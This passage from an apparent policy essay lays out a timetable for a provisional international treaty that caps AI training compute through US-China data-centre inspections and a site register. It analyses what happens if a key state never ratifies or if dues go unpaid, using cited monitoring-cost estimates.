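| Day 0 | Interim staff | Signatories apply the training cap and declaration rules provisionally. They elect a provisional council and fix the next body's opening date. |
| Day 1 | Interim staff, with American and Chinese inspectors | Each of the two countries admits the other's inspectors to its sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, under consent it gave in writing at signature. |
| Day 10 | The same | Governments register sites above 1,000. |
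| Day 90 | Provisional organisation | It opens and starts recruiting its own inspectors, provided the first year's money is in the bank. |
| Day 100 | Provisional organisation | The register covers sites above 100. |
| Months 5 to 10 | Provisional organisation | Inspectors train in volunteered data centres. |
| Month 12 | Provisional organisation | Inspectors search for hidden test runs. The cap falls to a third automatically, and does so every year. |
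| Month 18 | Formal organisation | The United States and China ratify on the same day. Inspections become a right. |
| Month 36 | Provisional organisation, if it still exists | It closes unless signatories vote to renew it for a year. |
| Month 60 | Formal organisation | The parties vote on conditions for larger training runs. |

Inspections on day 1 would need access but no new technology, because they would start with the simple chip counts that Scher and Thiergart describe.

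Month 18 is optimistic, because only one of the founding treaties in the first table, the atomic agency's statute, took effect sooner. The early steps also assume that existing laws let both governments order companies to open their data centres. If they need new laws, they should not sign until those are in place, because nobody could check the cap without them.

### If a key state never ratifies

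If China is ready to ratify but the American Senate never votes, month 18 will pass without the formal organisation opening. The cap, the register and the mutual inspections will continue provisionally. That is more than the test-ban commission has, because inspectors will have been inside the largest data centres since the first week.

Provisional application is also fragile, because a new US president could end it with a letter unless the treaty requires notice. Even four months' notice would give China time to respond before US companies could lawfully exceed the cap.

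Waiting for ratification without doing anything else would be a mistake, because in Gan's example the time available to respond to cheating falls from 7.1 months at month 18 to 5.7 at month 24. The two governments could stop this decline by adding no more chips until both had ratified, since only growing research capacity shortens the response time in the model. American chip companies would lose sales under such a freeze, which would give them a reason to lobby for ratification, though they might find it easier to lobby against the whole agreement.

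Other governments needn't wait if the treaty lets them waive the condition for themselves, as the Latin American nuclear-weapons ban did. They could then open the formal organisation and inspect one another. Meanwhile, the United States and China could agree to inspect each other under a separate agreement that Congress could approve by an ordinary vote.

The deadline at month 36 is meant to force that choice. The deadline would do harm if the provisional organisation closed and its records went into storage, so the founding resolution should name somebody to keep the register and cameras running for another six months. The timetable can therefore still work if a government keeps cooperating without ratifying, though the pause ends if the United States or China stops cooperating.

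### If the money runs out

Suppose a provisional organisation costs \$100 million a year, somewhat less than the test-ban commission. On the UN's scale, the United States would owe about 22 percent of that and China about 20. If neither paid and everyone else paid in full on the first day, the organisation would have \$58 million. At \$8.3 million a month, that money would last seven months. A reserve worth six months of spending would keep the organisation running until month 13.

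Monitoring could fail well before the bank account was empty. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to the amount. If the United States alone withheld its 22 percent and monitoring fell by that share from the most the two countries would pay for, the necessary response time would rise from 6.9 months to

$$\frac{6.9}{0.78} \approx 8.8,$$

and cooperation could hold only until about month 11 instead of month 18.9. The exact month depends on Gan's invented payoffs, but a modest shortfall could clearly shorten a pause by a lot.

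This is why the timetable schedules the first year's funding before recruitment starts. Opening posts to recruitment only as cash arrives would protect the secretariat from late payers, though it could delay the training course. Tying the larger budget to ratifications, as the OPCW's commission did, would not protect the secretariat, because a state can ratify and still pay late.

The most important inspections should also be funded outside the common budget. If Washington and Beijing each pay for their own inspectors in the other's data centres, those visits can continue while members of the provisional organisation argue about dues. Officials on loan can stay too, because their governments pay them. If dues fell short, the organisation would have to cut its own recruitment and its visits to smaller sites first, and the register last. Other governments would then depend heavily on what the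 two largest members chose to tell them. To avoid that, they could pay into a separate fund for a few observers at the American and Chinese sites, so that neither country could stop the observers' work by withholding its dues.
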